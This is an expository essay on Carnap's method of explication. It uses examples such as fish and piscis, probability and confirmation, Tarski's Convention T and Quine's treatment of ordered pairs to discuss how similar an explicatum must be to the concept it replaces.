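# Carnapian explication and conceptual engineering as standards for formalizing informal concepts

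## What explication is and how it begins

Explication means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for a given theoretical purpose. Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a leading member of the Vienna Circle, began using the word in this sense in 1945. He had previously spoken of "rational reconstruction", a broader term that he also applied to theories and whole bodies of belief. He gave his fullest account of the method in "On Explication", the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He was inspired partly by Karl Menger's exact definition of "dimension" in topology. Philosophers now often discuss explication as part of conceptual engineering, which involves assessing concepts and improving, replacing or creating them, rather than only describing them.

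Explication addresses a problem that arises whenever people prove things about ordinary notions. Suppose a scientist wants to know whether an experiment supports her theory, and a logician writes down a formula for "support" and proves theorems about it. Even if the proofs are flawless, they are about the formula, while the scientist asked her question in ordinary words. The theorems help her only to the extent that the formula can serve the purpose for which she used the word. A proof inside the formal system does not by itself establish that it can, because her ordinary notion is not part of the system.

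Carnap called the inexact concept the explicandum (plural explicanda) and the exact concept that replaces it the explicatum (plural explicata). His standard example is "fish", which in older usage meant roughly an animal that lives in water. The extension of this concept, the set of things it applies to, therefore included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with the narrower concept of a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout its life. Carnap used the Latin word *piscis* for the narrower concept to distinguish it from the older one. The extension of *piscis* excludes whales and seals.

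Carnap set four criteria for a good explicatum, all of them matters of degree. Similarity requires that people can use the explicatum in most cases where they have used the explicandum. Piscis, for example, still covers herring and trout. Exactness requires precise rules for using the explicatum within a connected system of concepts, and zoology provides such rules for "vertebrate" and "gills". Fruitfulness requires that the explicatum be useful for stating many laws or theorems. Cold-blooded vertebrates with gills have far more in common with one another than water-dwellers in general do, so zoologists can make more generalizations about them. Simplicity applies to both the definition and the laws stated with it, but it matters less than the other three criteria. A longer definition of piscis would have been only a minor drawback if it had allowed zoologists to state more laws.

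In Carnap's view, the zoologists changed a rule of language rather than discovering that whales are not fish, although facts about animals gave them the reason for the change. Whales *were* fish in the old sense of the word, and the people who called them so made no mistake. The zoologists could have defined an equally exact concept that still included whales and seals, and it would have been much closer to the old one. They chose piscis because they expected it to yield more general laws. (As Justus (2011) points out in *Carnap on concept determination*, biologists today exclude mammals mainly because of descent, and no longer because of shared bodily features.) The change did not oblige anyone outside zoology to speak differently. Carnap claimed that zoologists no longer needed the old concept for their science, since they could use the new one to say most of what they had said with the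 old, often in different words.

### Satisfactory, but never correct

When someone asks for the product of 3 and 5, both the question and the answer are in exact terms, and the answer is right or wrong. An explication starts from something inexact, since an exact explicandum would not need explicating. The problem therefore has no exact statement, although its solution must have one. Carnap concluded that it makes no good sense to ask whether an explicatum is correct. One can instead ask how satisfactory it is and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival.

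The inexactness of the explicandum does not by itself show that an explicatum cannot be incorrect. An inexact concept still has clear cases, and whales were clear cases of "fish" in the old sense. If inexactness were the only defense, the zoologists' concept piscis would be incorrect because it excludes whales. The exclusion is justified because it helped zoologists formulate laws about animals. Carnap thus relies on two grounds: old usage gives no correct answer in borderline cases, and the explicator may depart from it in clear cases when the theory gains enough by doing so.

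So one explicandum can have several good explicata. Justus compares two that ecologists use for the stability of an ecosystem. On the first, a system is stable if it stays near its equilibrium after being moved slightly away from it. On the second, a community of species is more stable the less its biomass fluctuates over time. An ecologist may prefer the first for a mathematical model and the second for field data, without having to claim that either is what "stability" really meant. According to *Methodology* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this open-endedness distinguishes Carnap's method from the older idea of analysis, associated with Bertrand Russell, on which an analysis is correct or incorrect. The same article adopts the philosopher Howard Stein's point that people comparing how well two explicata suit a purpose must do so in a language other than that of either one,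 so they cannot settle the question within either formal system.

An explicatum can still be unacceptable because it is inconsistent or because it fails on a case that nobody is prepared to give up. Brun (2015) remarks in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that an explication of hardness under which diamonds count as soft has failed.

### How explication differs from definition and analysis

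A dictionary definition reports how people use a word, and the report can be false. A free stipulation assigns a word a use. When the mathematician David Hilbert gave "ring" a new meaning in algebra, nobody could object that he had got rings wrong, because his definition didn't have to match the word's earlier meaning. Explication shares something with both dictionary definitions and stipulations, so writers often place it between them. Justus, for example, describes it as falling between dictionary definitions, which must preserve a word's meaning, and stipulations, which need not preserve any of it.

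Brun argues that an explication is never a definition, though it often contains one, because the two have different structures. A definition has two parts, the expression being defined and the expression that defines it. An explication has three, namely the explicandum, the explicatum, and a characterization of the explicatum. In the zoological case, these are the concept fish, the concept piscis, and (in a short version) the phrase "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". The definition joins piscis to the phrase by stipulating that they are exactly equivalent. Fish is not part of this definition. It is only similar to piscis, not equivalent, and whether it is similar enough depends on what zoologists want to do.

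The formula is a stipulation, so it cannot be false. But the choice to replace the old concept with it needs a defence, and that defence has to mention the old concept, the explicandum, which does not appear in the formula.

Brun also argues that a "precising" definition has the same three parts as an explication: an old concept, a new concept and a phrase that characterizes the new one. Textbooks use the term for a definition that settles a vague word's borderline cases and leaves the clear ones alone, such as a statute that defines an adult as a person of eighteen or over. Such a statute might seem to escape his argument because it is partly a report and partly a decision. Brun replies that the decision defines the new, exact concept, whereas a report would have to define the old one. The aim may still differ from that of an explication. Brun reserves the name "explication" for changes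 that serve a theory, and he treats changes made for smoother communication or clear regulations as a different kind of conceptual re-engineering, with the same structure but other standards of success.

Conceptual analysis and explication differ in what counts as failure. Traditional practitioners of analysis, such as G. E. Moore, wanted an account that means the same as the original concept, and they tested proposals against intuitive judgements about real and imaginary cases. A single convincing counterexample refutes an analysis, so one whale would have been enough to refute piscis as an analysis of the old concept of fish. If piscis is instead offered as an explicatum, the whale is a drawback that zoologists can weigh against the additional laws that piscis lets them state. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that a person who accepts such drawbacks has changed the subject, and much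 of the later debate concerns his objection.

### Clarifying the explicandum

An explication has two steps. The explicator first makes clear which concept she means to replace, and then introduces its replacement, the explicatum, by stating rules for its use. Carnap argued that because an inexact concept can't be stated exactly, the explicator must do everything possible in the first step to make it clear enough for practical purposes, or the discussion that follows may be worthless. He complained that philosophers very often skip this step. They ask "What is causality?", "What is life?" or "What is justice?" and start answering before checking that the word in the question is clear enough to start from.

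For Carnap, one person's use of a term is clear enough to another if the other can correctly predict how the first will interpret it in most simple, ordinary cases. Examples, counterexamples and a few informal remarks can make it that clear. In his simplest example, a speaker says that by "salt" she means the stuff in the kitchen, not the chemist's wide sense, which covers a large class of compounds. She has identified the explicandum but not yet explicated it. The explicatum, sodium chloride, comes afterwards. Likewise, to judge the logician Alfred Tarski's exact definition of truth for sentences of formal languages, one must know that the explicandum is "true" as people apply it to statements and reports, roughly in the sense of "accurate" or "not mistaken", and not as in "a true friend" or "a true democracy".

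Carnap's terms are slightly loose here, and Brun tidies them. The explicator begins with a word, which may have several meanings, and clarifies it by picking out one way of using it. That use is the concept the explicatum will replace. Brun also asks more of this first step than Carnap did. The explicator should name the system of concepts into which the explicatum will go and the purpose it will serve there. He illustrates this with Friedrich Mohs's scale of mineral hardness. The explicandum is "harder than", as said of minerals, in the sense of resistance to scratching rather than to bending or breaking. The framework is mineralogy, and the purpose is an ordering that is robust, easy to use, and helps to identify minerals. These choices lead readily to the explicatum, by which one mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other and leaves a visible mark. If the purpose had been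 to choose material for a bridge, the same English word would have led to a different explicatum.

*Explication* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this advice to the mathematician and philosopher Johann Heinrich Lambert, who in 1771 listed five preparations for fixing a concept. The writer should sort out the word's several meanings, collect its synonyms, survey related material (examples, counterexamples, and wider, narrower and neighbouring concepts), ask what purposes people use the word for, and study its history. Carnap's instructions are less detailed than Lambert's. He attended mostly to the second step of explication, specifying the new concept. The concepts he set out to explicate are the best evidence of how much depends on the first step.

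### Two concepts of probability

When Carnap wrote, philosophers and statisticians had long disputed what probability is. Some held that a probability is a relative frequency, such as the share of sixes in a very long run of throws of a die. Others held that it measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Both sides claimed to be explaining probability, and each could point to uses of the word that the other's account handled badly.

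Carnap proposed that theorists who disagreed about probability were using the word in two senses, so there were two explicanda. He labelled them probability₁, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and probability₂, relative frequency in the long run. A degree of confirmation belongs to a statement in relation to other statements that give the evidence. For Carnap it was a logical matter, so two people who have the same evidence and agree on the measure can work out the value without any new observation. A relative frequency belongs to a kind of event or a property, and one learns its value by observing.

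Suppose a die is loaded so that it shows six in 30 per cent of throws in the long run. Someone who does not know this has seen ten throws, one of them a six. On her evidence, the hypothesis that the next throw will be a six might have a degree of confirmation of around 0.15. This does not conflict with the figure of 0.3, which describes the die rather than how strongly her evidence supports the hypothesis. If she watched another thousand throws, the degree of confirmation would move towards 0.3, while the long-run frequency would stay the same. Evidence can also strongly or weakly support a hypothesis about a single past event, such as that a certain fire began in the kitchen, even though that fire happened only once and so has no long-run frequency.

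Exactness would not have prevented this confusion, because both concepts satisfy the same mathematical axioms and the symbol P can stand for either. Two people could write down the same formula and prove the same theorems while explicating different concepts, and only their informal explanations at the start would distinguish the two.

Later writers have accepted the distinction between two concepts more readily than Carnap's choice of the two. David Lewis, an American philosopher who praised the distinction, would have replaced Carnap's concepts with rational degree of belief and objective chance, respectively. Carnap's own view of confirmation also changed. In 1950 he still hoped to define one uniquely determined measure on purely logical grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later work dealt with ever larger classes of measures. This brings him closer to present-day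 Bayesians, who interpret P as the degrees of belief of an ideally rational agent.

### Absolute and incremental confirmation

Carnap used probability₁ to explicate "confirmation", as in a scientist's statement that an experiment confirmed her hypothesis. But "confirmation" has two meanings, which Carnap separated in the preface to the second edition of his book in 1962. P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before taking evidence E into account, and P(H | E) is its probability given E.

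E confirms H *absolutely* if P(H | E) is greater than some fixed threshold.

E confirms H *incrementally* if P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

The absolute concept of confirmation explicates the thought that H is likely to be true given E, while the incremental concept explicates the thought that E adds to the support for H. In casual speech, people use "confirm" for both, often without confusion, because evidence that makes a hypothesis likely has usually also raised its probability.

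However, the same evidence can confirm a hypothesis absolutely and disconfirm it incrementally. Let H be the hypothesis that a certain ferry will arrive on time, and let E be the report that there is fog in the strait. The ferry is punctual, so P(H) = 0.9, but fog slows it a little, so P(H | E) = 0.8. If the threshold for absolute confirmation is 0.7, E confirms H absolutely, because 0.8 is above 0.7, but disconfirms it incrementally, because 0.8 is below 0.9. A passenger should therefore still count on the ferry in this fog, even though the fog is not a reason to expect it on time. These judgments answer different questions, so there is no point in asking which is the real verdict of the evidence.

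So far this may seem a small matter of careful speech. It is more than that, because a person who runs the two senses together can derive an absurdity from them. In 1945 Carl Gustav Hempel, a philosopher of science with close ties to the Vienna Circle, pointed out that some innocent-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Three are enough:

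1. Every statement confirms whatever follows from it logically.
2. If E confirms a hypothesis, E also confirms any stronger hypothesis from which that hypothesis follows. (An observation that bears out Galileo's law of falling bodies seems to speak for a wider theory that implies the law.)
3. If E confirms a hypothesis, E also confirms everything that follows from that hypothesis.

Together, assumptions 1, 2 and 3 imply that any statement E confirms any statement H, however unrelated. E follows from itself, so by assumption 1, E confirms E. E also follows from the stronger statement "E and H", so by assumption 2, E confirms "E and H". H follows from "E and H", so by assumption 3, E confirms H. For example, fog in the strait would confirm both that the ferry's engine will catch fire and that it will not.

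The argument fails at a different step for each of the senses Carnap distinguished. Suppose that "confirms" means absolute confirmation throughout. Assumption 1 holds, because whatever follows from E has probability 1 given E. Assumption 3 also holds, because a consequence of a hypothesis is at least as probable as the hypothesis. Assumption 2 fails, so the derivation stops at its second step. For example, let the engine fire have a probability of 0.01 given fog. Then the probability of fog given fog is 1, but the probability of "fog and an engine fire" given fog is 0.01, far below the threshold.

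Suppose instead that "confirms" means incremental confirmation throughout, and let the probability of fog be 0.2. The first step holds, because learning that there is fog raises the probability of fog from 0.2 to 1. The second step also holds in this case, because learning that there is fog raises the probability of "fog and the ferry on time" from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.8. (Assumption 2 is not true of incremental confirmation in general, but this use of it works whenever E is uncertain and H has a nonzero probability given E.) The third step fails, because evidence can raise the probability of a conjunction while lowering the probability of one of its parts. "Fog and the ferry on time" entails that the ferry is on time, but learning that there is fog lowers the probability that the ferry is on time from 0.9 to 0.8.

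No single sense of "confirms" therefore makes the whole argument work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says, in more general terms, that some of Hempel's premises concern absolute confirmation and others incremental confirmation, and that the paradox comes from mixing them. Hempel's own definition of confirmation, which uses no probabilities, also avoids the paradox, because it does not satisfy all the premises. But Carnap's distinction also explains why each premise looked plausible, since a reader can silently interpret each one in the sense that makes it plausible.

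Carnap admitted in the preface of 1962 that he had failed to keep the two senses of "confirmation" properly apart in some parts of the first edition, even though he had criticized philosophers in its opening chapter for not clarifying their explicanda and had devoted another chapter to incremental support. It seems fair to infer that an explicator cannot finish clarifying before the formal work starts. The ambiguity in "confirmation" became visible partly because people had exact candidates to compare it with. Brun allows for this when he says that explicators will often have to go back and forth between the steps, and he counts the orderly, one-directional form of the official method among its limitations.

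Even the refined definitions don't specify which probabilities P stands for. Suppose P gives a scientist's present degrees of belief, and she has already learned E. Then P(E) is 1, P(H | E) equals P(H), and E confirms nothing incrementally, however impressive it was when she learned it. If P is instead an initial measure that does not yet take E into account, P(E) will normally be well below 1, and evidence she already knows can still confirm H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Carnap's scientist as relying on an initial measure of this kind. The formula is the same on both readings, so here too we need words outside the formula to specify what it explicates.

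### Surveys of ordinary usage

In all these examples, one person at a desk did the clarifying. Experimental philosophers offer to do it with data. They typically ask laypeople to apply concepts to constructed cases and analyse the answers statistically. Shepherd and Justus (2015), in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, call this clarifying "explication preparation" and argue that surveys can locate where a concept is vague, reveal that one word covers several concepts, expose biases and odd influences on people's judgements, and bring out a concept's central features.

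Their best example is innateness. Studies of how people use the concept have shown that it conflates three features: that a trait is fixed, that it is typical of its kind, and that it has a purpose. Traits of living things often have some of these features without the others. An explicatum that stayed close to ordinary usage would have to capture all three and their relations, and biologists would probably find little use for it. Somebody who knows this beforehand can decide to explicate one feature and drop the others. Carnap similarly distinguished the meanings of "probability", but he relied on his own sense of the language rather than a sample of speakers.

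Survey data can also leave it unclear what an explicatum should preserve. In a well-known experiment on intentional action, most people said that an agent had brought about a harmful side effect intentionally, but most said that a beneficial side effect was unintentional. This at first looked like a discovery about the concept, but later studies found that the asymmetry varies with the order of the questions and the respondent's personality, and that a significant minority does not show it. Further surveys cannot settle whether an explicatum of "intentional" should preserve the asymmetry, because they describe the concept people have, and the question is which concept to adopt. Shepherd and Justus accept this limit. They cite the philosopher Frank Jackson, who allowed that such data might be an essential first step but held that "polls won't be relevant to assessing the final product", and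 they criticize colleagues who treat the best psychological theory of people's intuitions about knowledge as a guide to what knowledge is. They propose using surveys as raw material for explication and Carnap's criteria to assess the result.

Pinder (2017), in *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?*, doubts that surveys help much even with the preparation for an explication. He considers two ways a survey might change the resulting explicatum and rejects both. The first is that it lets the explicator review the content of the old concept and decide what to keep. Pinder replies that explicators construct a new concept for a theoretical role and then evaluate that concept, not the content of the explicandum. The second is that the survey warns of vagueness and bias. He replies that a competent explicator already knows her field, and that the serious obstacles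 are theoretical ones. When the philosopher Sally Haslanger set out to say what gender is, her difficulties were whether females have anything social in common that could count as their gender, and whether any definition of "woman" would marginalize some women. Familiarity with the theory was enough to reveal these difficulties without a survey.

His other case is the word "planet". Astronomers agreed on nine planets but had no agreed definition when they began finding bodies comparable in size to Pluto in the Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that requires a planet, among other things, to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excluded Pluto. To arrive at a principled classification, astronomers had to study the properties of these bodies. Knowing what the public, or even astronomers, felt inclined to call a planet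 would not have helped.

The planet case is strong evidence that some good explications need no survey, but it does not support the wider claim that explicators never evaluate the content of the explicandum. To judge whether an explicatum is similar enough to the explicandum, an explicator needs some view of what the old concept did and which parts of that were worth keeping. Brun's version of the method requires her to write this down before she starts. If she is mistaken about how people use the word, a survey can correct her. It is harder to say how often she will be mistaken in a way that matters, and neither side offers a count. The innateness case supports Shepherd and Justus. The confirmation case seems to support Pinder more, since a derivation showed that the assumptions conflicted, and Carnap found his own mistake without a survey.

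Pinder observes that Shepherd and Justus leave it unclear whether they would survey laypeople or theorists, and that lay opinion would presumably be irrelevant when the explicandum comes from an earlier stage of a science. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach gives experiments a role in a different procedure, which he calls Oppenheimian explication. Pinder briefly describes it as a method for illuminating concepts. Surveys fit that procedure more naturally, because someone who wants to illuminate an existing concept has good reason to study how people use it.

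Pinder suggests moving the surveys from the first step to the second, where they would help explicators construct fruitful concepts. He argues partly that a concept is fruitful only if the relevant community takes it up, and that experiments can investigate whether people will do so. A concept may catch on, however, without helping anyone to state a law. Steffen Koch, in *Carnapian Explications, Experimental Philosophy, and Fruitful Concepts*, sides with Shepherd and Justus and keeps the surveys in the first step. The two proposals are compatible, since one survey could show an explicator that her word has three senses and a later one could show that her colleagues will not use the replacement.

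## How similar the new concept must be to the old one

Carnap's criterion of similarity only loosely limits how far an explicator may depart from the old concept. In 1950 he required that people be able to use the explicatum "in most cases in which the explicandum has so far been used", but added that "close similarity is not required, and considerable differences are permitted". He did not explain how to count the cases or what makes two concepts similar. They could be similar in what they apply to, in the structure of the systems they belong to, or in what people use them for. An explicatum can be similar to the old concept in one of these ways but not in another.

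### Undecided, new and reversed cases

In 2006, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that decided some open cases and reversed a clear one. It excluded both the newly found bodies beyond Neptune, which had no settled classification, and Pluto, which astronomers had accepted as a planet for more than seventy years.

An explicatum can also apply to cases that the old concept did not cover. Brun mentions temperature differences too small to feel. With a thermometer, one can say that a room is 0.04 °F warmer than the room next door, although nobody walking between them would have called it warmer. Physicists likewise assign a velocity of zero to a body that is not moving. People seldom object to such additions, because they do not conflict with any earlier use of the word.

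Reversals are harder to justify, and a stricter rule than Carnap's would forbid them. It would require the explicatum to apply to everything to which the explicandum clearly applies and to nothing to which the explicandum clearly does not, so the explicator would be free to decide only borderline cases. Piscis and the new concept of planet would both fail this test. Hanna, in *An Explication of ‘Explication’*, built his account around a rule of this kind and complained that Carnap and others appeared to hold inconsistent views about what makes an explication adequate.

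Hanna's complaint has some basis. Discussing Hempel's definition of confirming evidence, Carnap wrote that it is a much less serious objection to an explicatum to say it is too narrow than to say it is too wide. Yet in the same book he recommended some explicata because they cover more than the old concept did. Brun concludes that Carnap had no general rule about narrowing and widening, and that explicators have to decide case by case. That seems the best reading of Carnap. His remark makes sense for evidence, because a definition that is too wide lets irrelevant observations count as support, but it would be strange advice for temperature, where much of the gain comes from the extra distinctions the new concept makes.

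### Shared members

The most obvious way to measure similarity is to compare extensions. The old concept fish and the new concept piscis both apply to herring and trout, so they are similar to that extent. A very weak version of this account requires only that the two extensions share some members.

The botanical concept of a berry excludes strawberries and blackberries but includes bananas and aubergines. It overlaps with the everyday concept, since gooseberries are berries in both senses. The botanical concept works for botanists but not for a cook ordering berries for a tart, because aubergines would satisfy the order. The overlap is the same in both cases, so overlap alone cannot determine whether the explicatum is similar enough.

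Shared members are not necessary either. Mathematicians often construct numbers out of sets, which are collections determined entirely by their members. The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set, which has no members, and {x} stands for the set whose only member is x. Ernst Zermelo identified two with {{∅}}, and John von Neumann identified it with {∅, {∅}}. These sets differ because Zermelo's has one member and von Neumann's has two, so "two" cannot have stood for both before anyone defined it. Mathematicians find both definitions satisfactory, even though at least one of them must have an extension that shares nothing with the old concept's.

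Brun gives another example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who explicated "proposition" in two ways. A proposition is a function that assigns true or false to each possible world (each complete way things could have been), or equivalently the set of worlds in which it is true. No such function is a set of worlds, so the two explicata have no members in common, although anyone who knows one of them can work out the other. Logicians and mathematicians mostly explicate concepts like number and proposition, whose instances nobody can point to and check, so they have little use for an account of similarity that fails for such concepts, even if the concepts are peculiar.

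### Matching structure

The philosopher Nelson Goodman recognized in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) that a good new concept need not apply to any of the same things as the old one. He proposed comparing the whole system of old concepts with the whole system of new ones. The two systems should be isomorphic, meaning roughly that their objects can be paired off so that the relations among them stay the same.

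Zermelo's numbers begin ∅, {∅}, {{∅}}, and each later number is the set whose only member is the previous number. Von Neumann's begin ∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}, and each later number is the set of all previous numbers. In either series, we can pair 0 with the first set, 1 with the second, and so on. Whenever one number comes directly after another, its set comes directly after the other's. Both series therefore match the structure of the numbers, and it no longer matters that they contain different sets.

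The criterion does much worse with fish. Suppose the system consists of all animals and the single concept fish. A match would have to pair every old fish with a piscis and every other animal with an animal that is not a piscis. No such pairing exists, because the zoologists dropped the whales and seals, leaving fewer pisces than there were fish. Piscis fails because of this difference in number, which doesn't matter to zoologists. An arbitrary collection of animals would pass if it contained exactly as many animals as the old concept covered. Adding relations to the system, such as which animals eat which, would exclude the arbitrary collection, but piscis would still fail.

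This is not quite fair to Goodman. As Brun points out, he meant his criterion for entire systems, so it cannot serve as a criterion for explicating one concept at a time.

### An adequacy condition for truth

Before Tarski defined truth for formal languages, he stated an adequacy condition, a requirement that any acceptable definition would have to meet. In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) explain that Tarski distinguished these conditions of "material adequacy", which tie the formal account to the informal notion, from conditions of formal correctness, which concern only the inner workings of the theory. They regard the conditions of material adequacy as close to Carnap's criterion of similarity.

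Tarski called his condition for truth Convention T. A definition of "true" for a language meets it if the definition implies, for every sentence of that language, a statement of the form

*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where a name of the sentence replaces *s* and the sentence itself, or a translation of it, replaces *p*. (He also required that only sentences of the language count as true.) For the English sentence about snow, the definition must imply:

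"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

In the statement "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", the left-hand side is about a sentence, which is why it has quotation marks, and the right-hand side is about snow. Some definitions of truth do not imply this statement, even though it looks trivial. Suppose someone defines a true sentence as one that nearly all experts accept. Under that definition, "Snow is white" is true if and only if nearly all experts accept it. Because the experts might be mistaken about snow, the definition does not imply that the sentence is true if and only if snow is white, and so it fails.

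Convention T also determines which sentences are true, given the facts. Any two definitions that meet it for the same language make "Snow is white" true exactly when snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence, so they apply "true" to the same sentences. By contrast, Zermelo and von Neumann could define "two" as different objects.

Tarski's explicatum for truth is narrower than the ordinary notion. English speakers apply the English word "true" to English sentences, including ones that contain the word themselves, such as "This sentence is not true". Convention T would require that this sentence is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction. So no definition can consistently satisfy Convention T for all the old uses of "true", even though that requirement looked like the bare core of the concept. Tarski avoided the contradiction by defining truth only for languages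 that do not contain their own word for truth, and he stated each definition in a separate, richer language.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck observe that Tarski's definitions, somewhat unsurprisingly, pass the tests he set for them. They do not think this makes the tests ad hoc, because the tests presumably captured the core of the informal notion. Their argument depends on this assumption. A logician can prove that a definition meets Convention T, but the claim that Convention T expresses what matters about truth is a judgement about an informal concept and has to be defended in ordinary language.

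### The ordered pair

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher and logician W. V. Quine applied the same idea to explication in general. An explicator first identifies the functions that make an unclear expression worth keeping, then constructs a clear substitute that performs them. Quine took his main example from mathematics.

An ordered pair is a single object that stands for two objects in a fixed order. On a map with numbered grid lines, (3, 5) and (5, 3) are different places. Mathematicians also use ordered pairs to treat relations as sets. The relation of father to child, for example, becomes the set of all pairs whose first component is a father and whose second is one of his children, such as (Abraham, Isaac). Pairs must then be objects, since only objects can be members of a set, but what sort of object they could be is not obvious. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce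 answered that a pair is a "mental Diagram" made up of two images, one with a symbol attached that means "First" and the other with a symbol that means "Second".

Quine thought it better to admit that the notion was incomplete. Mathematicians had introduced it deliberately, and they needed it to satisfy only one condition:

(a, b) = (c, d) exactly when a = c and b = d.

Ordered pairs must satisfy the condition that (a, b) = (c, d) if and only if a = c and b = d. One direction is automatic, because if a = c and b = d, then (a, b) and (c, d) are the same pair under two descriptions. The substantial requirement is that equal pairs have the same first component and the same second component.

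The plain set {a, b} does not meet this requirement. A set depends only on its members and not on their order, so {3, 5} = {5, 3}, although 3 is not 5. The Polish mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski proposed the following definition instead:

(a, b) = {{a}, {a, b}}.

Under this definition, (3, 5) is {{3}, {3, 5}} and (5, 3) is {{5}, {3, 5}}. These sets are different because only the first has {3} as a member. To check the condition in general, we have to show that if {{a}, {a, b}} = {{c}, {c, d}}, then a = c and b = d.

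- Suppose a = b. Then {a, b} is just {a}, so the set on the left has {a} as its only member. The set on the right is the same set, so both {c} and {c, d} must equal {a}. It follows that c = a and d = a, and since a = b, we also have d = b.
- Suppose a ≠ b. Then the set on the left has two members, of which {a} contains one object and {a, b} contains two. The set on the right must therefore also have a member with one object, which can only be {c}, and a member with two, which can only be {c, d}. So {a} = {c}, which gives a = c, and {a, b} = {c, d}. Now b belongs to {c, d} but is not c, because c = a and a ≠ b. So b = d.

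Kuratowski's definition thus meets the condition, but it also makes the set {3} a member of the pair (3, 5), and the number 3 a member of every member of that pair. Nobody who looks up a place on a map, or says that Abraham was Isaac's father, means anything like this. These are surplus properties of the explicatum, which correspond to nothing in the explicandum.

Other definitions meet the condition and have different surplus properties. Norbert Wiener had earlier used a definition that Quine simplifies to {{a}, {b, ∅}}. {3, 5} is a member of the pair (3, 5) under Kuratowski's definition but not under this one. Raab (2021), in *Quine on Explication*, notes that the two definitions yield the same set only when the first component is the empty set. Someone who works only with natural numbers can even define the pair (a, b) as the number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ. Then (3, 5) is 8 × 243 = 1944 and (5, 3) is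 32 × 27 = 864. Different pairs always get different numbers because each number has only one prime factorization. Under this definition (3, 5) is greater than (5, 3), but under 3ᵃ × 2ᵇ it is smaller.

### Why surplus properties seemed harmless

Quine asked which version of the ordered pair is right and answered "All are". The versions conflict only over what he called "don't-cares", a computer engineers' term for cases where the result doesn't matter. If a proof relies only on the condition that equal pairs have equal first members and equal second members, its theorem holds under every version, so a mathematician could switch from Kuratowski's sets to Wiener's without correcting anything. Quine's slogan for this was "explication is elimination". By this he meant that people can use certain sets to do whatever they did with ordered pairs, so they need not suppose that pairs exist as well.

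Quine gave the same answer to an objection about numbers. Gottlob Frege had identified each number n with the class of all classes that have n members, and Giuseppe Peano objected that such classes have properties that numbers do not. Quine could accept that this is true of the old way of talking, but it counts against Frege only if he was claiming that "the number n" and "the class of all classes that have n members" mean the same, and an explicator makes no such claim.

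The argument assumes that people who use the definition rely only on the condition. Someone counting the different objects on a list that contains the number 1944 and the pair (3, 5) will find one if she has defined (a, b) as 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ, and two if she has defined pairs as Kuratowski's sets. Her answer depends on a surplus property that she can't detect from the condition, because the condition concerns only when one pair equals another. Mathematicians seldom get into such trouble, since they know which features of a definition they may rely on and choose another definition when a problem calls for it. A computer program that searches for anything satisfying a formal definition lacks this restraint.

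Quine also had to assume that the condition covers every use of the old notion. His condition on the natural numbers is that they form a progression, an infinite series in which each member has only finitely many members before it. Bertrand Russell had thought this insufficient, because numbers must also serve to count things. Quine replied that the members of any progression can do this. There are three apples on the table if one can pair the apples one to one with the numbers less than three, namely 0, 1 and 2. The condition therefore covers counting, but it took an argument to show this, and another apparent omission might turn out to be real. Quine conceded that the ordered pair is unusual in having requirements so "succinct and explicit".

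Raab points out another gap in such requirements, which he calls "purpose postulates". If a theory implies that there are no pairs, the condition on pairs holds trivially, because no pair could violate it. He therefore holds that, for an explication to succeed in Quine's sense, the theory must also prove that objects of the new kind exist.

Surplus properties do not matter on this account, but an explication requires a new expression whose function partly parallels that of the old one. Quine held that not every elimination is an explication. For example, we can eliminate the puzzling noun "sake" by treating "for the sake of" as a single preposition, so we need no theory of sakes. This is not an explication, because it puts nothing in the noun's place.

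### Carnap's replies in 1963

Carnap loosened the criterion of similarity in his replies to critics, published in 1963 in a volume of essays about his philosophy. Answering Strawson, he explained that the explicatum takes the place of the explicandum in the sense that "it is to be used for the same purpose as the explicandum", so similarity is no longer a matter of counting cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him as presupposing Quine's view of adequacy in this reply. Carnap had expressed a similar idea even before his 1950 book, which made the demand about "most cases". Raab quotes a passage from *Meaning and Necessity* (1947) in which Carnap asks only that the explicatum correspond to the explicandum in such a way that people can use it instead.

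In his reply to Goodman, Carnap accepted matching structure, but only as one standard among several. Depending on the project, the explicatum might need to have the same meaning as the explicandum, the same extension, or merely the same structure. He left the choice to whoever carries out the explication.

Carnap's list allows for both stricter and looser standards. If the explicatum must have exactly the same meaning as the explicandum, it will be just as vague, and the explication may seem pointless. Brun defends this as a limiting case. The explicator would still gain an explicit statement of how the concept connects with others in her theory, and she might define a concept that the theory had previously taken as basic. At the other extreme, requiring only a match of structure allows the new concept to apply to entirely different objects. These standards share no single degree of resemblance,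 but Carnap still generally required that the explicatum be able to serve the explicandum's purpose in the project at hand.

### Which cases count

Whether a new concept preserves "most cases" of the old one depends on what one counts. Almost all the individual animals that the old word "fish" covered were herring, cod and the like, so piscis preserves nearly all cases if one counts animals. It may preserve far fewer if one counts uses of the word in a nineteenth-century whaling port, where a large share of the talk about fish may have concerned whales. Carnap's wording does not favour either count, and zoologists had no reason to care about either. Brun therefore takes Carnap to have meant the relevant cases, however many there are, and holds that the purpose of the explication determines which cases are relevant.

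This interpretation makes the criterion usable, but it can also be abused. Suppose an economist explicates "poor" as "having a money income below a certain threshold". A critic points to a farmer who earns almost no money but grows more than enough food for his family. If the economist wants to decide who should receive food aid, the farmer is a relevant case, and the explicatum fails because it counts him as poor. If she wants to forecast how much people will spend in shops, she can reasonably dismiss him as a don't-care. But she cannot wait for the critic's objection and then choose the purpose that suits her, because she could then dismiss any counterexample and the criterion of similarity would exclude nothing.

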